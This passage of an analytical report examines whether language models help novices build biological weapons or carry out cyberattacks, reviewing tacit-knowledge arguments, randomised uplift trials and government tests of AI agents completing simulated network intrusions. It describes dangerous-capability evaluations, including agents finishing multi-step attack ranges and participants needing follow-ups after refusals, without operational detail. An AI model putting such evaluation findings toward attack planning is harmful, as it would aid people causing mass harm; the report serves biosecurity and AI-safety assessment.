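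Making the letters was also a much smaller undertaking than building a military weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley reserves the term "effective working weapon" for something that can cause mass casualties, so the letters probably don't qualify. Her definition suits the study of state arsenals but is too narrow for assessing terrorism, where an attack that kills five people and frightens a country also matters.

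### The argument from tacit knowledge

Several scholars have built a general argument on cases like Stepnogorsk. In outline:

1. Written instructions contain only part of what their authors know.
2. Every stage of a biological weapons programme needs some of the unwritten part.
3. People acquire the unwritten part by long practice or by working beside someone who has it.
4. A language model can supply only more written instructions.
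5. So a model can't give unskilled people what they lack.

The claim about written instructions has the most support, and much of it comes from outside weapons research. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term "tacit knowledge" to the study of science, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins studied an example from physics. During the cold war, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. According to Ouagrham-Gormley in the Hear This Idea interview, a scientist from the former Soviet Union eventually visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which involved hanging the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin. The British scientists then needed about a year of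 practice to get the same results.

The trick with the thread can be explained in a sentence, so a model could pass it on, but the year of practice can't be conveyed that way. The published work left out both, and calling both "tacit knowledge" makes it hard to judge how much a model could help.

Collins divides tacit knowledge into types, and Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) apply those types to biology in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. Ouagrham-Gormley instead classifies tacit knowledge by who holds it.

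| Type | What it consists of | How much of it words can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (Collins) | Things people could explain but haven't, for lack of time, willingness or awareness | Most of it, once someone asks |
| Somatic (Collins) | Physical skills that people learn by trial and error or from a teacher | Some, but the reader still has to practise |
| Collective (Collins) | What experts from different fields develop by working together | Little |
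| Personal (Ouagrham-Gormley) | One person's skill after years of practice, some of it unconscious | Some |
| Communal (Ouagrham-Gormley) | What a team knows jointly and no single member fully knows | Little, and it tends to vanish when the team splits up |
| Organisational (Ouagrham-Gormley) | An institution's habits, ways of reasoning and division of work | Some, as rules and procedures |

The conclusion depends on what newcomers mostly lack. If they lack the weak kind, a model that can draw on a wide literature and answer repeated questions could help them a lot. If they lack physical skill or a team that works well together, it would help them much less. Nobody has published a measurement of these proportions for weapons work, and they probably differ from stage to stage.

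Collins describes two ways of acquiring tacit knowledge, learning by example and learning by doing. Learning by doing requires no teacher, only time and a willingness to fail repeatedly. Aum had some of both and still failed, but a person who learns this way can improve. The argument therefore supports the claim that unskilled people will take a long time and usually give up or fail, but it does not show that none of them will ever succeed.

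The claim that every stage needs unwritten knowledge is easiest to defend for large programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley says that replicating past work requires every form of tacit knowledge and that no single person can have them all. The 2001 anthrax letters may be an exception, if the FBI was right that one scientist was responsible. One experienced person may know enough for a small attack, even if a mass-casualty weapon would need many people.

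### Does new technology remove the need for skill?

People who worry about biological weapons often reply that technology is making the skills unnecessary. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, as a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They thought this knowledge was one of the most important barriers to biological weapons.

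Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies assess these weapons, has been the most persistent critic of this "de-skilling" idea. *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, her 2013 article in a CIA journal, contrasts two views of progress. The "biotech revolution" view is that tools and information spread around the world, get cheaper and let almost anyone do what once took experts. Vogel prefers the "biotech evolution" view, in which useful inventions come out of decades of work by teams, and moving a technique to a new laboratory can be a research project in itself. She cites long-term case studies in which biotechnology innovations typically took 35 years to mature.

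Vogel also studied two experiments that had alarmed security officials. She found that one depended on a judgement its researchers made by eye and feel. People without that skill failed to repeat the work even though they had the materials and written protocols. The other took ten researchers several years, with help from three companies. NC State, a university in North Carolina, reports that she later interviewed specialists in synthetic biology and learned that even experienced ones often had trouble replicating results from their own fields.

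Her cases are better evidence about frontier research than about routine work. Experiments that make the news are difficult almost by definition, and techniques often get easier after the first success. A 35-year wait for a commercial product is also a poor guide to how long a weapon would take to develop, because a company's product must be safe, legal and profitable.

Jefferson and colleagues looked at beginners instead. They describe a student who joined a synthetic biology competition to get laboratory experience and gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. Members of an amateur biology group said it had taken them weeks to master one of the most elementary laboratory techniques. Jefferson and colleagues also compare synthetic biology to aircraft manufacturing, where companies assemble planes from standard parts but members of the public still can't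 build an airliner. They accept that standardisation reduces the need for craft skill in some parts of the work.

Technology can completely replace a tacit skill. A bread machine kneads dough for people who have never learned how dough should feel. Its owner still can't run a bakery, which takes staff, suppliers, premises and judgement about many other things. The example supports both sides, since one task no longer takes skill but the business as a whole still needs most of the skill it did before. Threat modellers need to know whether the task that got easier was one that had been stopping people.

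George Mason University (2024) summarises Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new tools, including AI, demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. This is true of a lot of laboratory equipment but much less true of simple appliances such as bread machines, so it needs evidence for each tool, as does the opposite prediction that a tool will let anyone do the work. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she recommends observing what working scientists can do with AI, including where they get stuck. This would be useful evidence, although scientists already have most of the skills that novices lack.

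### Brent and McKelvey's case, and the reply

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the RAND research institute, challenges the tacit knowledge argument most directly. Brent and McKelvey want analysts to stop presuming that tacit knowledge protects anyone. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they define it as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate. By this definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. They then divide what people usually call tacit knowledge into separate abilities, and argue that each can be made explicit and that a model might be able to give guidance on it.

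Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training and taught himself to build a bomb, largely from the internet. He had to choose between methods, adapt to what he had and work out why things failed. They regard his work as more complex than the relevant work in biology. They also questioned three language models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that developers who rely on the tacit knowledge barrier in their safety assessments are underestimating the risk. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly warns that language models can substitute for knowledge that used to require decades of experience.

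The bomb-maker is a strong counterexample to the claim that self-taught outsiders can't do difficult technical work. Danzig thought that a trained chemist could follow a recipe, and this man had no training. But he worked in chemistry, which was also the part of Aum's programme that succeeded. The complexity of a procedure doesn't determine how much physical skill it requires, so comparing the complexity of chemistry and biology doesn't settle the matter. He is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so his example shows that success is possible but not how likely it is.

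People who know the subject judged from the conversations that a model can produce correct guidance on a hard task, but this doesn't show that a novice could carry out the task. Laboratory trials that compare novices with and without a model test that more directly.

Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this line of argument, without naming Brent and McKelvey, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She says that analysts have avoided the problem by defining tacit knowledge narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that better tools can turn into text. She agrees that some tacit knowledge is like that, but says the rest includes skills that people don't know they have, knowledge that exists only in a team, and an organisation's habits. She adds that beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory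 skills or the ability to adjust to local conditions.

Her objection to the definition is sound. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone writes it down, then writing some of it down proves nothing about the rest. Brent and McKelvey would have to show that the remaining tacit knowledge is small or doesn't matter, and their examples of one bomb-maker and three chatbots are not enough to show that.

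Errors were a serious problem for the novices in DFRLab's experiment with GPT-3.5, but the point about errors has weakened as models have become more accurate. Greater accuracy doesn't reduce the need for practice in the same way. Her points about teams and organisations are most convincing for a programme that aims at mass casualties, and less so for one or two people with modest aims, who have no organisation to run.

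Her position could also become impossible to refute. If an untrained group succeeded, someone could always say it must have had the tacit knowledge after all. To avoid this, both sides would need to say in advance what a group with a given level of training, time and advice should be able to do.

### What a few failures can prove

*Barriers to Bioweapons* covers five programmes. By Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, and those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed. The three that failed were all secret, and people often cite them as evidence that secret programmes don't work.

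Three failures are too few to show that secret biological weapons programmes rarely succeed. If each programme had an even chance of success, three in a row would still fail one time in eight. Even if each had a 63% chance, all three would fail about one time in twenty, a common statistical threshold for ruling something out. Ruling out a 5% chance of success by the same standard would require 59 failures and no successes. This calculation treats the programmes as independent and equally capable, which they weren't, but a more realistic one would not make three cases strong evidence.

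The record is mixed, because the Soviet programme also became secret after 1972, when the Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons, yet it kept producing them. Ouagrham-Gormley says that the failed programmes were organised much like the Soviet one. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed her book for Eden and colleagues, asks how the Soviets accomplished anything if that kind of organisation ruins a programme. She replies that some directors worked around the system, and that the Soviets achieved little for what they spent. By the 1960s they had only caught up with the Americans despite a 20-year head start, and in their last two decades they failed to produce weapons from genetically engineered agents.

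The reply is plausible, but the resulting theory attributes failures to bad organisation and successes to unusual people. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thinks the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence that a better-run one would fail too. Similarly, a badly run programme's failure without language models is poor evidence of what a well-run one could do with them.

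Whether a programme failed also depends on what counts as failure. Hymans points out that the South African programme's main task was to develop weapons for assassinations, and that death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. He also cites the 1979 accident at a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax leak killed dozens of people. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident and the weapon was still in development. She is right, but a product its makers considered unfinished still killed people. Armies want weapons with predictable effects that spare their own troops, and a group without those concerns might be satisfied with much less.

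Some terrorists never tried to make biological weapons. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by prominent American politicians and scholars of a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. The predictions were wrong, and no biological attack on that scale happened in that time. This doesn't show how hard the weapons are to make, because most terrorists may not have wanted them. Egert argues that terrorist groups can get quicker and more certain results from conventional weapons. But their preferences can change. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying that such weapons were easy to produce.

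Secrecy also distorts the record. A small programme that failed quietly would leave little trace, as failed hackers do, but so would one that built a weapon and never used it.

Detailed histories can still show things that a count of failures can't. Stepnogorsk, even as a single case, shows that a well-supplied plant with the full instructions could be stuck for years. The histories are weakest as evidence of what better advice would change. Secrecy cut the Iraqi and South African programmes off from most outside experts, and Aum had few people it could ask. A group with a language model can get answers drawn from the published literature at any hour, though the company running the model may be watching. None of the five programmes had anything like this, so their histories can't show how much difference it would make.

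## Controlled trials of people working with language models

Randomised uplift trials directly measure how a language model affects people's performance. Researchers give everyone the same task and randomly choose who may use a model. If people chose for themselves, those who chose AI might also be more motivated or better with computers, so any difference in results might not be due to the model. Random assignment tends to even out such differences.

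The tasks in these trials have to be safe and legal, so they represent only part of an attack. Participants in cyber trials break into practice systems, and those in biology trials work with low-risk materials. The organisers also provide the workplace and equipment. The trials therefore measure the effect of advice and code on people who already have access and logistics, and can't show how many people would have obtained these on their own.

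### What the comparison group changes

The size of the uplift depends on what people without the model are allowed to use. In the biology trials, the comparison group had the internet but no language models, so the difference between the groups measures what a model adds to search engines, textbooks and videos. In the main cyber trial, the comparison group had no access to AI. Such comparisons are suited to testing whether chatbots have made attackers more capable than before.

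A company deciding whether to release another model needs to know how much it would help novices beyond what existing models already do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological task, using either the new model, Beam, or another company's model, Kimi K3. A trial of this kind would find no uplift if both models tripled a novice's chances. That result could be a fair reason to release Beam, but it wouldn't show that novices with AI are harmless.

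### The cyber trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of AI help for unskilled hackers. RAND ran the test for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants worked on three attack chains that involved moving through networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

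Most of the estimated gains in finishing a whole chain were statistically insignificant. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so their completion rates couldn't show much uplift, however much the model helped with individual steps.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with a technical background. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more from AI. The difference may partly reflect how easy the chain was, because technical participants who would have finished without AI can't improve on this measure.

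The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would raise performance throughout. Suppose 100 novices try an attack, 40 get past the first step, and a quarter of those finish. If a model raises the 40 to 60 but makes the later steps no easier, 15 novices finish instead of 10.

Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. Basic skills would help a real beginner just as much, but someone who badly wants to break into a company may not need a chatbot to keep him interested. To the extent that motivation explains the gains, the trial could overstate how much AI helps real attackers get started. But Aguirre and colleagues also warn security teams to expect more persistent attackers, and persistence helps a lot when an attacker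 can retry.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant. The figures may understate how much AI speeds up any one person, because the finishers with AI probably included some weaker participants who would otherwise have given up.

Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused an answer at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The results therefore describe models with safeguards that were at least partly working. Someone running an open-weight model without safeguards would avoid the delay, but the model would usually be somewhat weaker.

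### The laboratory trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest biology trial, which recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The organisers had arranged access to models without safety classifiers, which could otherwise have blocked some requests for help.

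Three of the five tasks formed the core, a simplified and low-risk stand-in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The results for single tasks look better for AI. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the percentages below, which correspond to these head counts.

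| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The AI group had 79 successes on the core tasks and the internet group had 65, but one more person in the internet group completed all of them. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who completed both the DNA and virus tasks had completed every core task. In the AI group, 12 people completed the DNA task and 14 the virus task, but only four completed both. In the internet group, 14 completed the DNA task and nine the virus task, and five completed both. Active Site points out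 that one or two lucky participants can change a result this small.

The trial's clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and significant among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). But this was one of several comparisons, and the analysis of regular attendees leaves out people who dropped out, which makes the two groups less comparable.

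Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the steps follow one another and more people in the AI group started the tasks, which would tend to put that group ahead at every later step too. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The best guess is that AI gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

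*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

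The second attempts show even less, because the organisers helped people who were stuck. The paper reports three eventual successes in the internet group, but the attempts it describes add up to two. The researchers' observations during the pilot are more useful than its success counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later version stopped doing this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

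The two laboratory trials also had opposite design problems. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy, since people without AI could mostly do it. The core tasks in the larger trial were too hard for almost everyone. It is easiest to see whether AI helps people finish a task when most people can't finish it without AI but can with it.

### Tests on a computer and on paper

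AI helped novices far more when they could do the whole task at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to coding tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Some novices worked with several language models and others with the internet alone.

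Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without language models to just over 17% with them, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of success rates. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

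AI didn't help on one of the eight sets, a long design problem. Novices with AI scored 0.53 and novices without it scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. For this problem, unlike the others, the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect the advantage disappeared because participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other sets came from locating and supplying explicit knowledge. However, the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the design problem, and the models sometimes refused to help with it.

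Language models seem to help people less with writing a complete plan than with answering separate questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. One group used a model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third used a search engine and revised the plan with a model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

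This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one, which is useful because someone who already has a decent plan may need different help from a beginner. Gupta and colleagues also decided beforehand what would count as "material" uplift, a term that one developer's safety policy had left vague. The experts sometimes rated the AI-assisted plans as highly as instruction from an expert, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. So even when no laboratory work was involved, expert-sounding text didn't reliably improve a novice's whole plan by the study's standard.

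### Why better answers did not produce more finishers

Zhang et al. and Hong et al. used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model quality probably doesn't explain the difference between their results. Access to a model plausibly multiplied novices' success rate by about 2.4 to 5.3 in the computer tests and by 0.74 to 2.6 in the laboratory. These ranges barely overlap. The tasks and participants differed, but if novices mainly lacked answers, a tool that tripled their number of correct answers should have helped more of them finish the laboratory tasks.

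Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think less of the AI's help, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

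But tacit knowledge explains the results on individual tasks less well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people normally learn from a mentor. Yet novices did better at this than at any other core task, even without AI. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which starts with choosing materials, a step that requires no hands-on work.

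In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the notebooks and chat transcripts from that task to see what had gone wrong. They found that 27 people in the AI group had combined the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Because only 12 succeeded, this made it look as though most had failed at the bench, but many had requested several options, only some of which were right.

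That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. It still suggests that the group lost about as many successes to a lack of correct text as to a lack of practical skill. The models had often given wrong advice on the part of the task they should have been best at.

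Participants with only the internet did about as well on this task, so the wrong advice doesn't mean that the models made people worse. Those participants must have had trouble too, and the models failed to remove an obstacle that was already there. The trial therefore doesn't prove that physical skill is the only barrier, because there may be an earlier one that better models can remove.

The cyber trial involved no bench work, and a model could in principle have written everything the participants needed, but almost nobody finished the harder chains. Novices still had to know what to ask, apply the answer and notice when it was wrong. In the biology tests, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

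So part of the apparent bottleneck may have been the person passing messages between the model and the task, rather than the task itself. In hacking, an attacker can remove that person. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the RAND trial's challenges to AI agents built on 2026 models, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The retest both used newer models and removed the novice, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the bench work unless the group has robots that can do it.

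### Small numbers and surprised experts

The most common objection to the biology trial is that it was too small to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did in either group that, by their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from about 7% to 12%.

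The objection is correct, so the trial does not show that AI is no help. The trial is more useful for estimating the largest effect AI could have had. For a typical task, the upper end of the plausible range was 2.6-fold, so a much larger effect is unlikely.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. The weapons scientists in Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews made a similar mistake when they first said that terrorists would find the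 work easy.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, their median estimate was 0.7%, roughly double the original one. These are opinions about a rare event, and the definition includes laboratory accidents. But the forecasters evidently thought that novices who were five times as successful in the lab would still face other obstacles to causing a catastrophe.

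### Models that have since improved

Every trial of this kind is out of date by the time it appears. One of the biology trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation group METR, notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise. He suggests running such trials every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model.

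There is good evidence that repeating the trial with newer models would find more uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make the consequential mistakes they saw in the transcripts, and cope much better with badly written questions. These improvements would help most with planning in the DNA task. The calculation above suggests that they could at most double the number of successes in that task before bench work became the limit, unless better advice improved the bench work too.

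It is harder to say whether it would. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real points in laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The tasks were also research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, not beginners' exercises, though a novice whose experiment has failed also needs to know what to try next.

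Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar gap among trained scientists. It cites a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They had been too optimistic about AI the first time and may have overcorrected.

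The latest trials don't yet settle the question. The Beam trial used a model from 2026, but its participants only wrote plans, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection, the company behind Beam, says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

In hacking, the objection about old models mostly holds. Almost no one in the RAND trial could solve its harder challenges in 2025, but a person with no cyber expertise who can install a coding agent can now get them solved in an afternoon. A threat model that relies on the trial's small effects would underestimate what a beginner can do to an undefended, unpatched system. The challenges had no active defenders, so they don't show that a beginner could do the same to a well-run network.

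### People who had not learned to use AI

Perhaps the participants used the models badly. Everyone in the biology trial had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker would have months to learn, and could use tools that others had built around the models. METR's author thinks trials may underestimate real-world effects for these reasons, though he says nobody yet knows whether they underestimate or overestimate them.

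Neither the amount of text that people exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that lack of practice with the models wasn't the main problem, since people who are struggling may ask more questions, and those questions may not be good ones. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did better when they deferred more to the models, so some participants with access to a correct answer must have rejected it.

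The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no need to hide. The tasks were also separate, so nobody had to carry an imperfect product from one step to the next. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these differences, but they mostly affect the absolute success rates, so the 5% and 7% are poor estimates of how often a real group would succeed.

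### Novices or people with some training?

All the participants in the laboratory trials were beginners, who are arguably the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The *LabBench* results give some support to this. By adding a one-sentence hint, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents already had the knowledge to choose the right step. A person with some training could often supply such a hint, while a novice couldn't.

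Some of Aum Shinrikyo's members had scientific training, and so did the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters. People who already have some of the necessary skills may be able to finish the work with AI some time before a trial shows that complete beginners can.

The case for studying novices is that there are many of them. In the cyber trial, they also appeared to gain more than technical participants did. In the biology trial, there was no sign that people with more experience benefited more from AI when growing cells, but all the participants were inexperienced, so the trial was unlikely to detect a difference.

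Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 partly trained people attempt an attack, and AI triples the novices' chance of success but only doubles the trained people's, from 20% to 40%. The trained group goes from four successes to eight. If the novices' chance rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, they go from one success to three, so the trained group accounts for most of the increase despite its smaller relative gain. If the novices' chance instead rises from 2% to 6%, they go from 20 successes to 60 and account for most of the increase.

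The main question is whether beginners have a real chance to begin with, and people interpret the evidence differently. Five people in the biology trial completed the core tasks with only the internet for help. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. But the five people who finished had everything they needed at hand, and a real project would involve many more stages, any of which could fail.

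Trials with trained people would help to settle this, but they are harder to run. METR's author explains that experts are harder to recruit than students, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that the research needs closer supervision because its results could be dangerous. Experts also vary more. A trial that compared someone three years out of a doctorate with someone who had run a laboratory for twenty years would need many more participants than the biology trial had, or would have to test each person both with and without AI.

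## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks and industrial equipment

Unlike the chatbots in the RAND trial, an agent can work on a network without a person relaying messages. Given a goal, it issues a command, reads the computer's response and chooses the next command. It can repeat this for hours.

Most of an intruder's work inside a network consists of looking through lists of machines and accounts, reading settings files and error messages, and trying things to see what happens. Security specialists have usually attributed skill at this to experience, and in ransomware that skill looked like the most likely limit on the number of victims. But the work is all reading and typing, so a model that can write the attackers' code may also be able to do the rest of their work on the network. If so, a threat model that assumes people must still do that work could be badly wrong.

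The argument from tacit knowledge is also weaker here than in biology. An agent carries out instructions itself, whereas the argument assumes that a model can only supply more written instructions, which somebody still has to learn to carry out. An agent can also learn by doing, since a failed command usually wastes almost nothing and produces an error message at once. A person growing cells may wait days to find out that something went wrong.

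Intruders can't learn everything they need to know from error messages. They can't see on their screens that an analyst has noticed an odd login, and a pump's controls may not show whether stopping it would wreck the plant or only inconvenience the staff. If quick feedback lets agents do without experience, they should improve fastest at moving through networks, and more slowly at staying hidden or causing physical damage.

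### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges in which an agent has to complete a whole attack. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and requires seven steps.

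*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

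The best single run on the company network completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the agent had done only about 43% of the work.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute now put the expert's time at 20 hours, so these time estimates are rough. The model could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the failure doesn't show whether AI struggles with industrial equipment.

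The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the weaker version tested first was an early internal one, and that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at that version's scores.

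Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on the company network. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better nearly one time in five. The industrial result is stronger evidence of improvement, because all the other models had failed Cooling Tower in every attempt.

### What a larger budget buys

Agents get further when they can use more tokens. On the company network, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million. If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would reach about 22 steps with a billion tokens and would need nearly 40 billion to finish all 32.

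The pattern is unlikely to hold that far, but the calculation shows that using more tokens is an inefficient way to finish an attack if the model is too weak. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on 100 million tokens, so switching to the newer model helped about as much as using ten times as many tokens.

Buying more tokens takes no technical skill, so an attacker with money but no expertise can let the agent keep trying. A low test score may only mean that the testers stopped the agent early. The AI Security Institute, for example, stops models at 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks, because without the limit they succeed too often for the institute to measure how long a task they can manage.

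### Zero Energy

In both early ranges, the designers had planted a weakness for the agent to find. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, without one. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The protections included a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious programs. The testers gave agents nothing but the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

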